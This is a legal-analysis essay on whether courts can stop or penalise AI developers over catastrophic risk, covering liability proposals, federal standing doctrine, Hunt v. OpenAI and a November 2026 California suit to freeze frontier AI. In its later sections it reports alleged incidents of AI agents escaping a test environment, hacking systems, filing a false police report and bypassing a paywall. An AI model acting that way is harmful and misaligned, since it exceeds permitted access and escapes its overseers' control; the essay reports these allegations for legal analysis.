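A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes as "light-touch" would limit liability. Developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that might lead to excessive lawsuits. Under the misuse rule, if a student made a pathogen with a model's help, the developer could argue that only the student was liable, and the student could not pay for the damage. If that argument succeeded, damages would give the developer no reason to prevent such a disaster, however much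 money it had.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, has taken the opposite position in model legislation for US states. According to its summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the legislation would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, so victims would not have to prove a defect. A victim could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions for five years. The legislation's stated purpose, in the full text, is to make the companies that create the risk bear the cost of catastrophes. Strict liability cannot achieve this by itself, because victims would still bear most of the cost if the developer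 went bankrupt.

Any federal bill that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

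## Suing in US federal court over a harm that has not happened

Damages require an injury, so people who want a developer to withdraw a dangerous model before it kills anyone need an injunction. In a US federal court, they must first show that they have standing. Article III of the Constitution allows federal judges to decide only "cases" and "controversies", and a judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing must dismiss the suit without hearing evidence of how dangerous the defendant's conduct is. State courts do not have to follow Article III, and some have looser standing rules.

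### Injury, cause and redress

The federal test has three parts. The plaintiff needs an injury in fact, which can be a future injury if it is imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a court order must be likely to prevent or repair it.

Suppose a dam has a crack and engineers expect it to fail next winter. A farmer just downstream can satisfy all three parts of the standing test. A flood would destroy her house, the owner has neglected the repairs, and a court can order the owner to make them. A taxpayer 500 miles away who worries about neglected dams has no injury of his own. Even the farmer would have trouble with redress if someone else's failing dam would flood her house anyway.

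Like the farmer downstream of the dam, a person who fears an AI catastrophe would be harmed if it happened, but no expert can say how likely it is or when it would happen. Most of the case law on future harm concerns this kind of uncertainty.

### How likely the harm must be

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people whom they expected the government to monitor. The Supreme Court denied them standing by five votes to four because the harm was not "certainly impending". Five things had to happen first. The government had to target one of the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law and not some other power, get approval from a special court, succeed in the interception, and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. A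 chain like this can be improbable even if every link is likely. If each step had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five would be

0.8⁵ = about 33%.

Some of the plaintiffs had travelled abroad to talk to their contacts in person. The Court did not count the cost of these trips as an injury, because otherwise people could obtain standing by spending money out of fear. A resident who bought masks and stored food because of the invented model could not count that spending as an injury either.

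The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that the harm be "certainly impending," which suggests near certainty. It acknowledged this in a footnote in *Clapper*. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court listed the two phrases as alternatives, but it has never said what percentage counts as a substantial risk.

A federal judge in New York applied the looser phrase to an AI model in a copyright case that news publishers brought against OpenAI. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that the judge refused an injunction because the publishers had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would repeat their articles word for word. The judge reasoned that the training data came from so many sources that the model was unlikely to reproduce any particular article. This reasoning would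 be a problem for anyone worried about rare failures, because a model used by a billion people can be very unlikely to harm any given person and still be likely to harm someone.

The plaintiffs in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) were further from the harm. They were doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone, and they challenged Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions that had made it easier to obtain. They argued that some women who took the drug would have complications, and that treating those women might violate the doctors' consciences or take time away from other patients. The Court unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing, because federal law already protected them from having to take part in abortions and the link between the FDA's decisions and any doctor's workload was too weak. The Court said that accepting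 such a link would also let firefighters sue over relaxed building codes.

The doctors had also suggested that somebody must be able to challenge the FDA. The Court answered that the lack of any other plaintiff is not a reason to find standing, and that some disputes belong to the political process. This may be the most important point in the case for risks that have no identifiable claimant, because it means a plaintiff cannot get into federal court by arguing that otherwise nobody will be able to sue until it is too late.

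### Why a risk alone does not support damages

The previous sections described a hypothetical statute that would entitle each resident to $3 for every year of exposure to the invented model. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes a claim under such a statute almost impossible in federal court. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of people Americans may not do business with, such as terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing an alert on his credit report.

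Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried these alerts. During the seven months the class covered, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, while the misleading alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, again by five votes to four, that on the main claim only the 1,853 had a concrete injury. It compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

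The 6,332 class members argued that they had at least faced a risk that TransUnion would send out the alerts. The Court replied that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction, but that a risk which never materialises does not by itself support damages. For example, a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely would ordinarily have no grounds to sue.

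The risk in *TransUnion* was large, since about 23% of the class (1,853 of 8,185) had their alerts sent out within seven months. Justice Kagan asked in dissent why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. If people who escaped a risk of that size cannot recover, residents who escaped a yearly risk of 1 in 3.3 million certainly cannot. The Court did not decide whether a separate injury caused by knowing about a risk, such as emotional distress, would be enough, and it noted that the other 6,332 class members had not shown that they even knew about the alerts.

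### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sought an injunction under these rules when he sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He had spent two years trying to persuade the state's legislators to regulate AI. Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted the court to make OpenAI pause its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research.

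Hunt brought claims for public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public), defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. He also relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the claims. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that weighing a whole society's interests was a matter of policy.

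In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's complaint on 17 September 2025, mainly for lack of standing. Her ruling italicises the verbs in Hunt's allegations: professional jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and security problems "might" affect defence infrastructure. She considered these harms speculative, and many of them too general to be concrete.

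Changing the verb to "will" would not have helped Hunt without facts to support it. He needed to allege a sequence of events that ended with an injury to himself, and give some reason to think it likely. For example, a translator in Honolulu whose main client had announced that it would replace her with ChatGPT in March could describe a concrete loss on a known date, though she would still have to explain why the law forbids it. Otake quoted the "certainly impending" standard and did not discuss "substantial risk", but Hunt's allegations would probably have failed under either.

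Hunt's second difficulty was that he had alleged harm to Hawaii rather than to himself. Otake wrote that he had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because a concrete injury counts even if many people share it. The Supreme Court gave mass torts as an example in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). But Hunt's allegations about tourism, the Hawaiian language and democracy did not describe anything that would happen to him personally. An allegation that he faced a measurable chance of dying would have been particular to him, but he would then have had to prove that chance.

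He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart, and that this was enough under Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. Otake answered that federal courts apply a stricter test. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer specialist had sued over the danger that an error in a missile warning system could start a nuclear war. The appeals court called his professional insight irrelevant and required a personal stake in the outcome. The people best able to recognise a technical danger therefore get no special access to the courts, even when they are suing to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, including them.

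The third problem was redress. OpenAI pointed out that other companies' comparable AI systems would remain available if it left Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market and that stopping a major contributor should be enough. Otake agreed with OpenAI, and said the climate case Hunt relied on, *Massachusetts v. EPA*, was different because Congress had authorised that kind of suit.

This part of the ruling is easier to defend for some harms than for others. If the feared harm is job losses and OpenAI's customers would switch to a rival, an injunction achieves little. But suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster. Withdrawing one model lowers the total risk by about a fifth, provided that dangerous users do not move to the other four. The Supreme Court held in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) that an order does not have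 to cure every injury a plaintiff suffers. Hunt's request had a more basic flaw for catastrophes because it covered only Hawaii, and an engineered virus made with ChatGPT's help in Ohio could still reach Honolulu.

Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed a long complaint that mixed claims about personal data with warnings about AI's risks to humanity. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society but told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

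Otake permanently dismissed Hunt's public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She let him rewrite the other four claims because he could conceivably describe an actual or imminent injury. She did not decide whether AI safety is a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president, as OpenAI had argued. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again requested an injunction, and on 9 October 2025 Otake told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it alone would not prevent them. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint.

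### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the same court to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European physics organisation CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared its collisions might create tiny black holes or other exotic objects that would destroy the Earth. They sued the Department of Energy because the United States had helped pay for the machine, and argued that the department should first have prepared an environmental study.

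The Hawaii court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in September 2008 without deciding whether the collider was safe. Federal law requires an environmental study only for a major federal action, and the court found that the collider was not one because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, when the collider had already been producing high-energy collisions for several months. It held that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative and because the destruction of the Earth could not be attributed to the lack of an American study.

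Physicists had good arguments that the experiment was safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and dense stars for billions of years, with greater energy than the experiment would produce, without destroying them. The law professor Eric Johnson focused on how a judge could tell whether such arguments were right. His paper *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains why the usual methods don't work here. A court deciding on a preliminary injunction compares the harm to each side, but if one possible harm is the end of the world, any probability above zero seems to outweigh the harm from delay. A judge who followed that logic would have to stop every experiment that someone could claim might end the world. Judges also can't check the physics themselves, and almost everyone who can is in a profession that wants the experiment to go ahead.

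Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim. They can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the calculations are likely to contain errors, whether anyone with no stake has reviewed them, whether the organisation has reasons to overlook bad news, and whether the argument for safety keeps changing. For example, CERN's 2003 safety report relied partly on the prediction that tiny black holes would evaporate, which nobody had observed, and later work had to add arguments that did not depend on it.

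Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a mathematical reason for this approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which also used the collider as its example. A very small risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. All three figures are invented. The overall risk is then

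0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 = about one in a million,

a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A sceptic could fairly object that the last figure is a guess, and that a plaintiff could produce an alarming total for any technology by guessing high.

Johnson's questions would favor AI plaintiffs more than they favored Wagner. The physicists who built the collider insisted that it was harmless, whereas Hunt could quote a 2023 statement, signed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Warnings from people who would profit by staying silent deserve some weight, but they don't show how likely extinction is, and all of this matters only once a plaintiff has standing.

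### Courts that count small risks

Some federal appeals courts have been more willing to accept small probabilities of harm, usually in suits against government agencies over health and safety. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), Michael Baur, who ate beef, challenged the government for allowing meat from cattle too sick to stand into the food supply. He feared catching the human form of mad cow disease. The appeals court in New York granted him standing a week before the government announced the first infected cow in the United States. It reasoned that the probability a plaintiff has to show should depend on how severe the harm would be, and noted that the government's own studies supported parts of his case.

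In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the appeals court in Washington, DC, put a number on such a risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that allowed continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The damage would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The judges first rejected the case after calculating that the rule raised each person's annual chance of death by roughly 1 in 4 billion. They then reheard it and considered the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer, which even an opponent of the suit put at about 1 in 200,000. Because the NRDC had nearly half a million members, the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, but the group lost the case.

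The same court was much less receptive the next year in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), where a consumer group argued that a federal standard for tyre pressure warnings was too weak and would lead to more car accidents. The court doubted whether increased risk alone should ever count as an injury, since almost any decision by a regulator slightly increases everyone's risk. It followed its earlier cases but required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included, and said judges should read "substantial" very strictly. It asked for better statistics, and in 2008 it found the group's figures inadequate.

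Suppose an association with 500,000 members sues over the invented model. The table compares its case with the NRDC's, using the 1 in 200,000 figure and assuming the skin cancers occur independently.

| | Ozone rule | Invented model, in use for 80 years | Invented model, in use for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to one member | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 41,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.5 | about 12 | about 0.45 |
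| Chance that any member is harmed | about 92% | about 0.8% | about 0.03% |

If the model stays in use for a lifetime, each member's risk is almost five times the one the court accepted, and the harm is death instead of a treatable cancer. The association should have standing on the court's arithmetic, but the last row shows that the court's inference would no longer hold. The court found standing because at least one member would probably get cancer. Skin cancers strike people separately, so a few cases are almost bound to occur among half a million members. The invented disaster either kills about 1,500 members at once or kills none, and there is a 99.2% chance that it kills none over 80 years. Developers also replace their models often, and over three years even the individual risk is well below that of the NRDC's members.

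*Public Citizen* would be harder to satisfy. The 100 deaths a year expected from the model would add about 0.003% to the roughly three million annual deaths in a country the size of the United States, which few judges would call a substantial increase. The association could answer that the model is the only source of this kind of disaster, so it raises that risk from zero. This would help with the first requirement but not the second, because a 1 in 3.3 million yearly chance of death is still small. The result would change if the plaintiffs could prove a much higher risk. If the disaster had a 10% chance of happening each year, each resident's yearly risk of dying in it would be 1 in 3,300, more than twice an average American's risk of dying in a road accident.

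The Supreme Court has since made the NRDC's approach less secure. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it refused to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its many members would visit the forests affected by a regulation. The group had to identify a member who would suffer harm, unless the challenged activity affected all its members. An association suing over the invented model could use that exception, because every member faces the same danger. Its main obstacle would be showing that the risk is large enough, especially after *Clapper*.

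Even a plaintiff with standing would have to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, to get a preliminary injunction under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). A 1 in 10,000 chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the harm would be a million deaths.

### Is exposure to risk already a harm?

All these cases treat the harm as a future event. Some philosophers of law think that imposing a serious risk on a person already harms them. If they are right, residents exposed to a dangerous model do not need to prove that an injury is imminent, because they already have one.

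Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in avoiding risk that is separate from their interest in avoiding injury, and that someone who increases their risk sets back that interest even if no injury follows. Consistent with this view, people pay more for safer cars and for houses outside flood zones, and those who never have an accident do not usually conclude that they wasted the money.

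Stephen Perry argued in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that being exposed to a risk is not in itself a harm. Suppose 1% of the people who breathe a chemical get cancer from it, and that genes determine which ones. A woman without those genes was never going to get ill. The 1% figure describes a group she belongs to and reflects other people's ignorance about her. If doctors learned about her genes, their estimate of her risk would fall to zero, although nothing in her life had changed. Perry concludes that the chemical has not damaged her interests. Tort law is mostly consistent with this view. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court refused damages for emotional distress to a healthy railway worker whose job had covered him in asbestos dust, though his experts put his added risk of dying from a related disease at between 1% and 5%.

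Perry's objection is stronger for the invented model than for asbestos. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 would only reflect how worried a well-informed person should be. That makes it harder to say that a developer has injured someone, because all it has done is give well-informed people a reason to worry.

In *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), John Oberdiek offers a version of Finkelstein's conclusion that avoids this difficulty. He compares risk to a trap laid across someone's path, which takes away a safe way to walk even if she never steps on it. His objection is to the loss of safe options, and a resident who can't escape an engineered pandemic by moving house has arguably lost all of them. But people who live with other people's cars and power stations are in the same position, and a judge couldn't use either theory to decide which risks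 are large enough to count.

### An order to protect one named woman

Courts act before harm occurs when they can identify whom it threatens. In April 2026 a woman suing under the name Jane Doe asked a California state court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), which her lawyers at Edelson PC filed, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. He also allegedly left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats, but a court ordered his release on 8 April because of a procedural failure by the state.

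Doe's lawyers told the court that California law lets a plaintiff seek an injunction before a threatened violation of her rights occurs. The judge weighs her chance of winning at trial and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Her lawyers argued that blocking one account would not harm OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April, four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

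Doe would probably have had standing in federal court too. She had already suffered months of harassment, but past harm alone is not enough for an injunction. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not get an injunction against chokeholds without showing that they were likely to choke him again. Doe could show that her harasser was likely to harm her again, because he had threatened her by name and had just left custody. Redress was less certain, since he could have turned to another company's chatbot, just as Hawaiians could have if Hunt had won.

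The suit also asks for changes that would protect people other than Doe. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, Doe wants OpenAI to stop offering therapy through ChatGPT and to prevent the chatbot from writing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people. Kahn's reported order included neither change.

OpenAI's safety system had flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it. Edelson PC says the company upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised. If the flag was correct, he endangered far more people than Doe. None of them could have sought the order she obtained, because they did not know about the flag and nobody could have identified them. Doe learned of the flag only because he had copied her on his emails to OpenAI.

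In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that even this narrow order raises serious free speech problems, because it cut off a man's access to a source of information though he was not a party to the case. Volokh also suspects that the lawyers misread a chat entitled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which they presented as a sign of violent plans. He thinks it was more likely about the man's theories of sleep apnea in pregnancy. An injunction withdrawing a whole model would cut off millions of users who had threatened nobody, and the judge would probably hear from very few of them.

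## The November 2026 suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued five frontier AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking a much broader order than the one Tamlyn Hunt sought in Hawaii. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its best system on the filing date. It would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research toward more capable AI. It would allow models already on the market to remain there.

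Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, the online child safety group Heat Initiative, and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the federal case about tyre pressure warnings. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no ruling had been reported and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, and the parties often agree to extend that deadline, so the first ruling may not come until 2027.

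### Incidents and warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, then lists smaller incidents. AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These opening examples all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

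The rest of the opening consists mostly of the companies' own warnings. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. SpaceX's Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was milder, citing "safety concerns" about cybersecurity and biological risk, as well as the need to keep humanity in control. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

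These statements are useful evidence, but not all of them are equally strong. California's rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against that company, but Amodei's estimate is not an admission by Google. It was also a guess about the future of AI in general. Suppose the whole 25% came from the next 50 frontier models, spread evenly. Each would then carry a risk of

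1 − 0.75^(1/50) = about 0.6%,

which is far above the invented model's 1 in 10,000 a year. But nobody knows how to divide the figure, and a future that goes really badly need not involve mass death.

Anthropic's amended securities filing, from the week of the lawsuit, may be harder to dismiss as careless talk. The plaintiffs quote it as warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, because investors may sue over an omission. The warning also gives no probability of such an incident.

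### What the Unfair Competition Law prohibits

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Despite the law's name, the plaintiff does not have to be a competitor. A practice violates the law if it is any one of the three, and the nonprofits rely on "unlawful" and "unfair."

Because the UCL bans "unlawful" business practices, a court can treat a business's breach of almost any federal, state or local rule as a violation of the UCL, even if that rule gives private people no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could directly enforce the criminal law against those sales.

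"Unfair" covers practices that no other law forbids. California courts disagree about how to test for unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already written into law. A third group asks whether the practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

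The choice of test would matter for the invented model. Under the first test, a judge would weigh the model's expected toll of 100 deaths a year against its benefits to users. The third test includes a similar comparison, but residents would easily satisfy the part about avoidance, because they cannot avoid an engineered pandemic by declining to use a chatbot. For the second test, the plaintiffs could point to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

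A private plaintiff under the UCL can get an injunction and restitution, which is the return of money or property the defendant took, but not damages. A judge can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice, so the statute expressly covers conduct that has not started. An injunction also does not depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster.

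### Proposition 64 and the Aetna case

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public without having suffered any harm. If that rule had survived, a resident worried about the invented model could have sued at once. But some lawyers abused the rule. The Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm with no injured clients, sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and pressed them for quick settlements.

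In November 2004, about 59% of California voters approved Proposition 64, which ended this practice. A private plaintiff must now have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair competition. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without having lost anything. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses this power against OpenAI in the same court and also alleges public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that suit on 17 November, five days after the nonprofits filed theirs.

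A private plaintiff's loss can be tiny. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted a claim by people who had bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them if the label had been accurate.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) extended this reasoning to organisations that had bought nothing. The association represents doctors. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy intended to stop doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network, and the association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating it and helping doctors respond. The California Supreme Court rejected Aetna's argument that this was an advocacy group's ordinary work and not a loss. It reasoned that staff time has economic value, and that an organisation loses property when it has to spend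 that time on a problem the defendant created.

The court required that the organisation have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the spending be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. Otherwise any group could create its own standing by hiring a lawyer. The association could go to trial, but it still had to prove its loss there to establish standing.

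### Whether the nonprofits can sue

The nonprofits claim the same kind of loss. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten. One of them, Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it moved resources to work on AI risks. If the court follows *Aetna*, these organisations can sue in place of an identifiable victim.

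The loss that lets an organisation sue can then differ from the harm it wants to prevent. If staff time costs $60 an hour (an invented figure), 200 hours are worth $12,000. The organisation has already lost that money, so a judge can let it sue without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It can also ask for an injunction that protects the general public. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that one person who meets the requirements of Proposition 64 can do this without bringing a class action. A resident with only a $3 share of the yearly risk still has no case, even though a catastrophe could kill her.

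The companies' best argument may be that *Aetna* is out of date. Proposition 64 borrowed the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and its text refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution. In *Aetna*, the California judges drew on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue because lies about which flats were available had impaired its counselling service. A year after *Aetna*, the US Supreme Court read *Havens* narrowly in the mifepristone case described earlier. Medical associations that had joined the doctors in that suit pointed to what they had spent on research and public education about the drug, but the Court said an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

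The nonprofits have a good reply, at least for now. The California Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of California statutes, so a San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Aetna* unless that court departs from it. The state's constitution also has no equivalent of Article III. But if the case reaches the California Supreme Court, the justices could decide that voters in 2004 meant to adopt the federal test along with any later changes to it.

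Causation is the weaker part of the nonprofits' claim to standing. Their loss must result from what the companies have done, and staff time spent responding to actual break-ins fits that requirement much better than time spent preparing for a superintelligence that nobody has built. The companies could also object that a group founded to work on AI risk has not diverted resources by doing that work. This objection would be weaker against Public Citizen, which has campaigned on a wide range of consumer issues since 1971. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough for the injunction, though its loss would have to be traceable to each company.

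The companies might prefer a federal court, where this loss probably would not be enough for standing, but moving the case there would be hard. The nonprofits have sued only under state law. Defendants can move some state cases to federal court because the two sides come from different states, but not when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, as most of these companies are. The companies could argue that the suit depends on a question of federal law. Even if that worked, a federal judge who found no standing would have to send the case back to the state court in San Francisco instead of dismissing it.

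### Finding an unlawful or unfair practice

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems build better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI as capable as people (artificial general intelligence) or more so (superintelligence)
- deploying advanced models despite their catastrophic risks
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
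- deploying models that could get out of their developers' control

Hacking is a crime in California, but the main statute applies only to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission. If an AI agent broke into a library's server while its developer's staff were asleep, the staff could say they knew nothing about it. No statute names any of the other practices as an offence, so the plaintiffs need a more general law to borrow.

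The suit is based on public nuisance. In California, a nuisance includes anything that is injurious to health or interferes with the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. ABC News reports similar allegations of danger to public health and interference with the use of property such as computer systems. A danger shared by everyone is an obstacle in many federal cases, but here it helps make the nuisance public.

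Normally a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way, and the companies will probably argue that the nonprofits are using the UCL to get around this rule. The nonprofits' best answer is *Lucky Stores*. Proposition 64 changed who may bring a UCL case, but it did not reduce the laws that a plaintiff can borrow.

The executives' warnings may help the plaintiffs more as evidence of what the companies knew than as forecasts. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The plaintiffs did not have to show that the companies knew which child would be poisoned. The nonprofits could similarly argue that a developer need not know about each break-in if it knows that its agents are prone to them.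 This argument works well for hacking and escapes but is less certain for catastrophic risk. Lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas here the court would have to treat a danger that has not yet hurt anyone as a present interference with the public's health.

If the nuisance claim failed, the plaintiffs could still argue that the practices were unfair under the UCL. The companies might answer that SB 53 implicitly permits frontier development by regulating it. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a UCL plaintiff cannot attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely not prohibiting it. SB 53's requirement that companies publish a safety plan probably does not permit them to do whatever the plan describes.

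### From break-ins to a catastrophe

Even a judge who agreed that the break-ins were a nuisance might think the requested order was the wrong one. If a chemical plant has had several small leaks, a court would normally order the owner to fix the valves, not forbid the owner to build any larger plant. None of the listed incidents caused anything like mass death, and the obvious response to agents escaping from a test environment is to require a more secure one.

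The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the claims about existential threats remain speculative. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs tend to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Nobody can predict exactly how aircraft or medicines will behave either, yet regulators allow them because people can test, monitor and limit the risks.

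A California precedent also favours the companies. Several cities and counties sued gun makers for public nuisance and under the UCL, alleging that careless sales practices put guns into criminals' hands. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), the appeals court ruled against the cities and counties because they had not shown that the practices caused the harm, and the undisputed danger of guns could not replace that proof.

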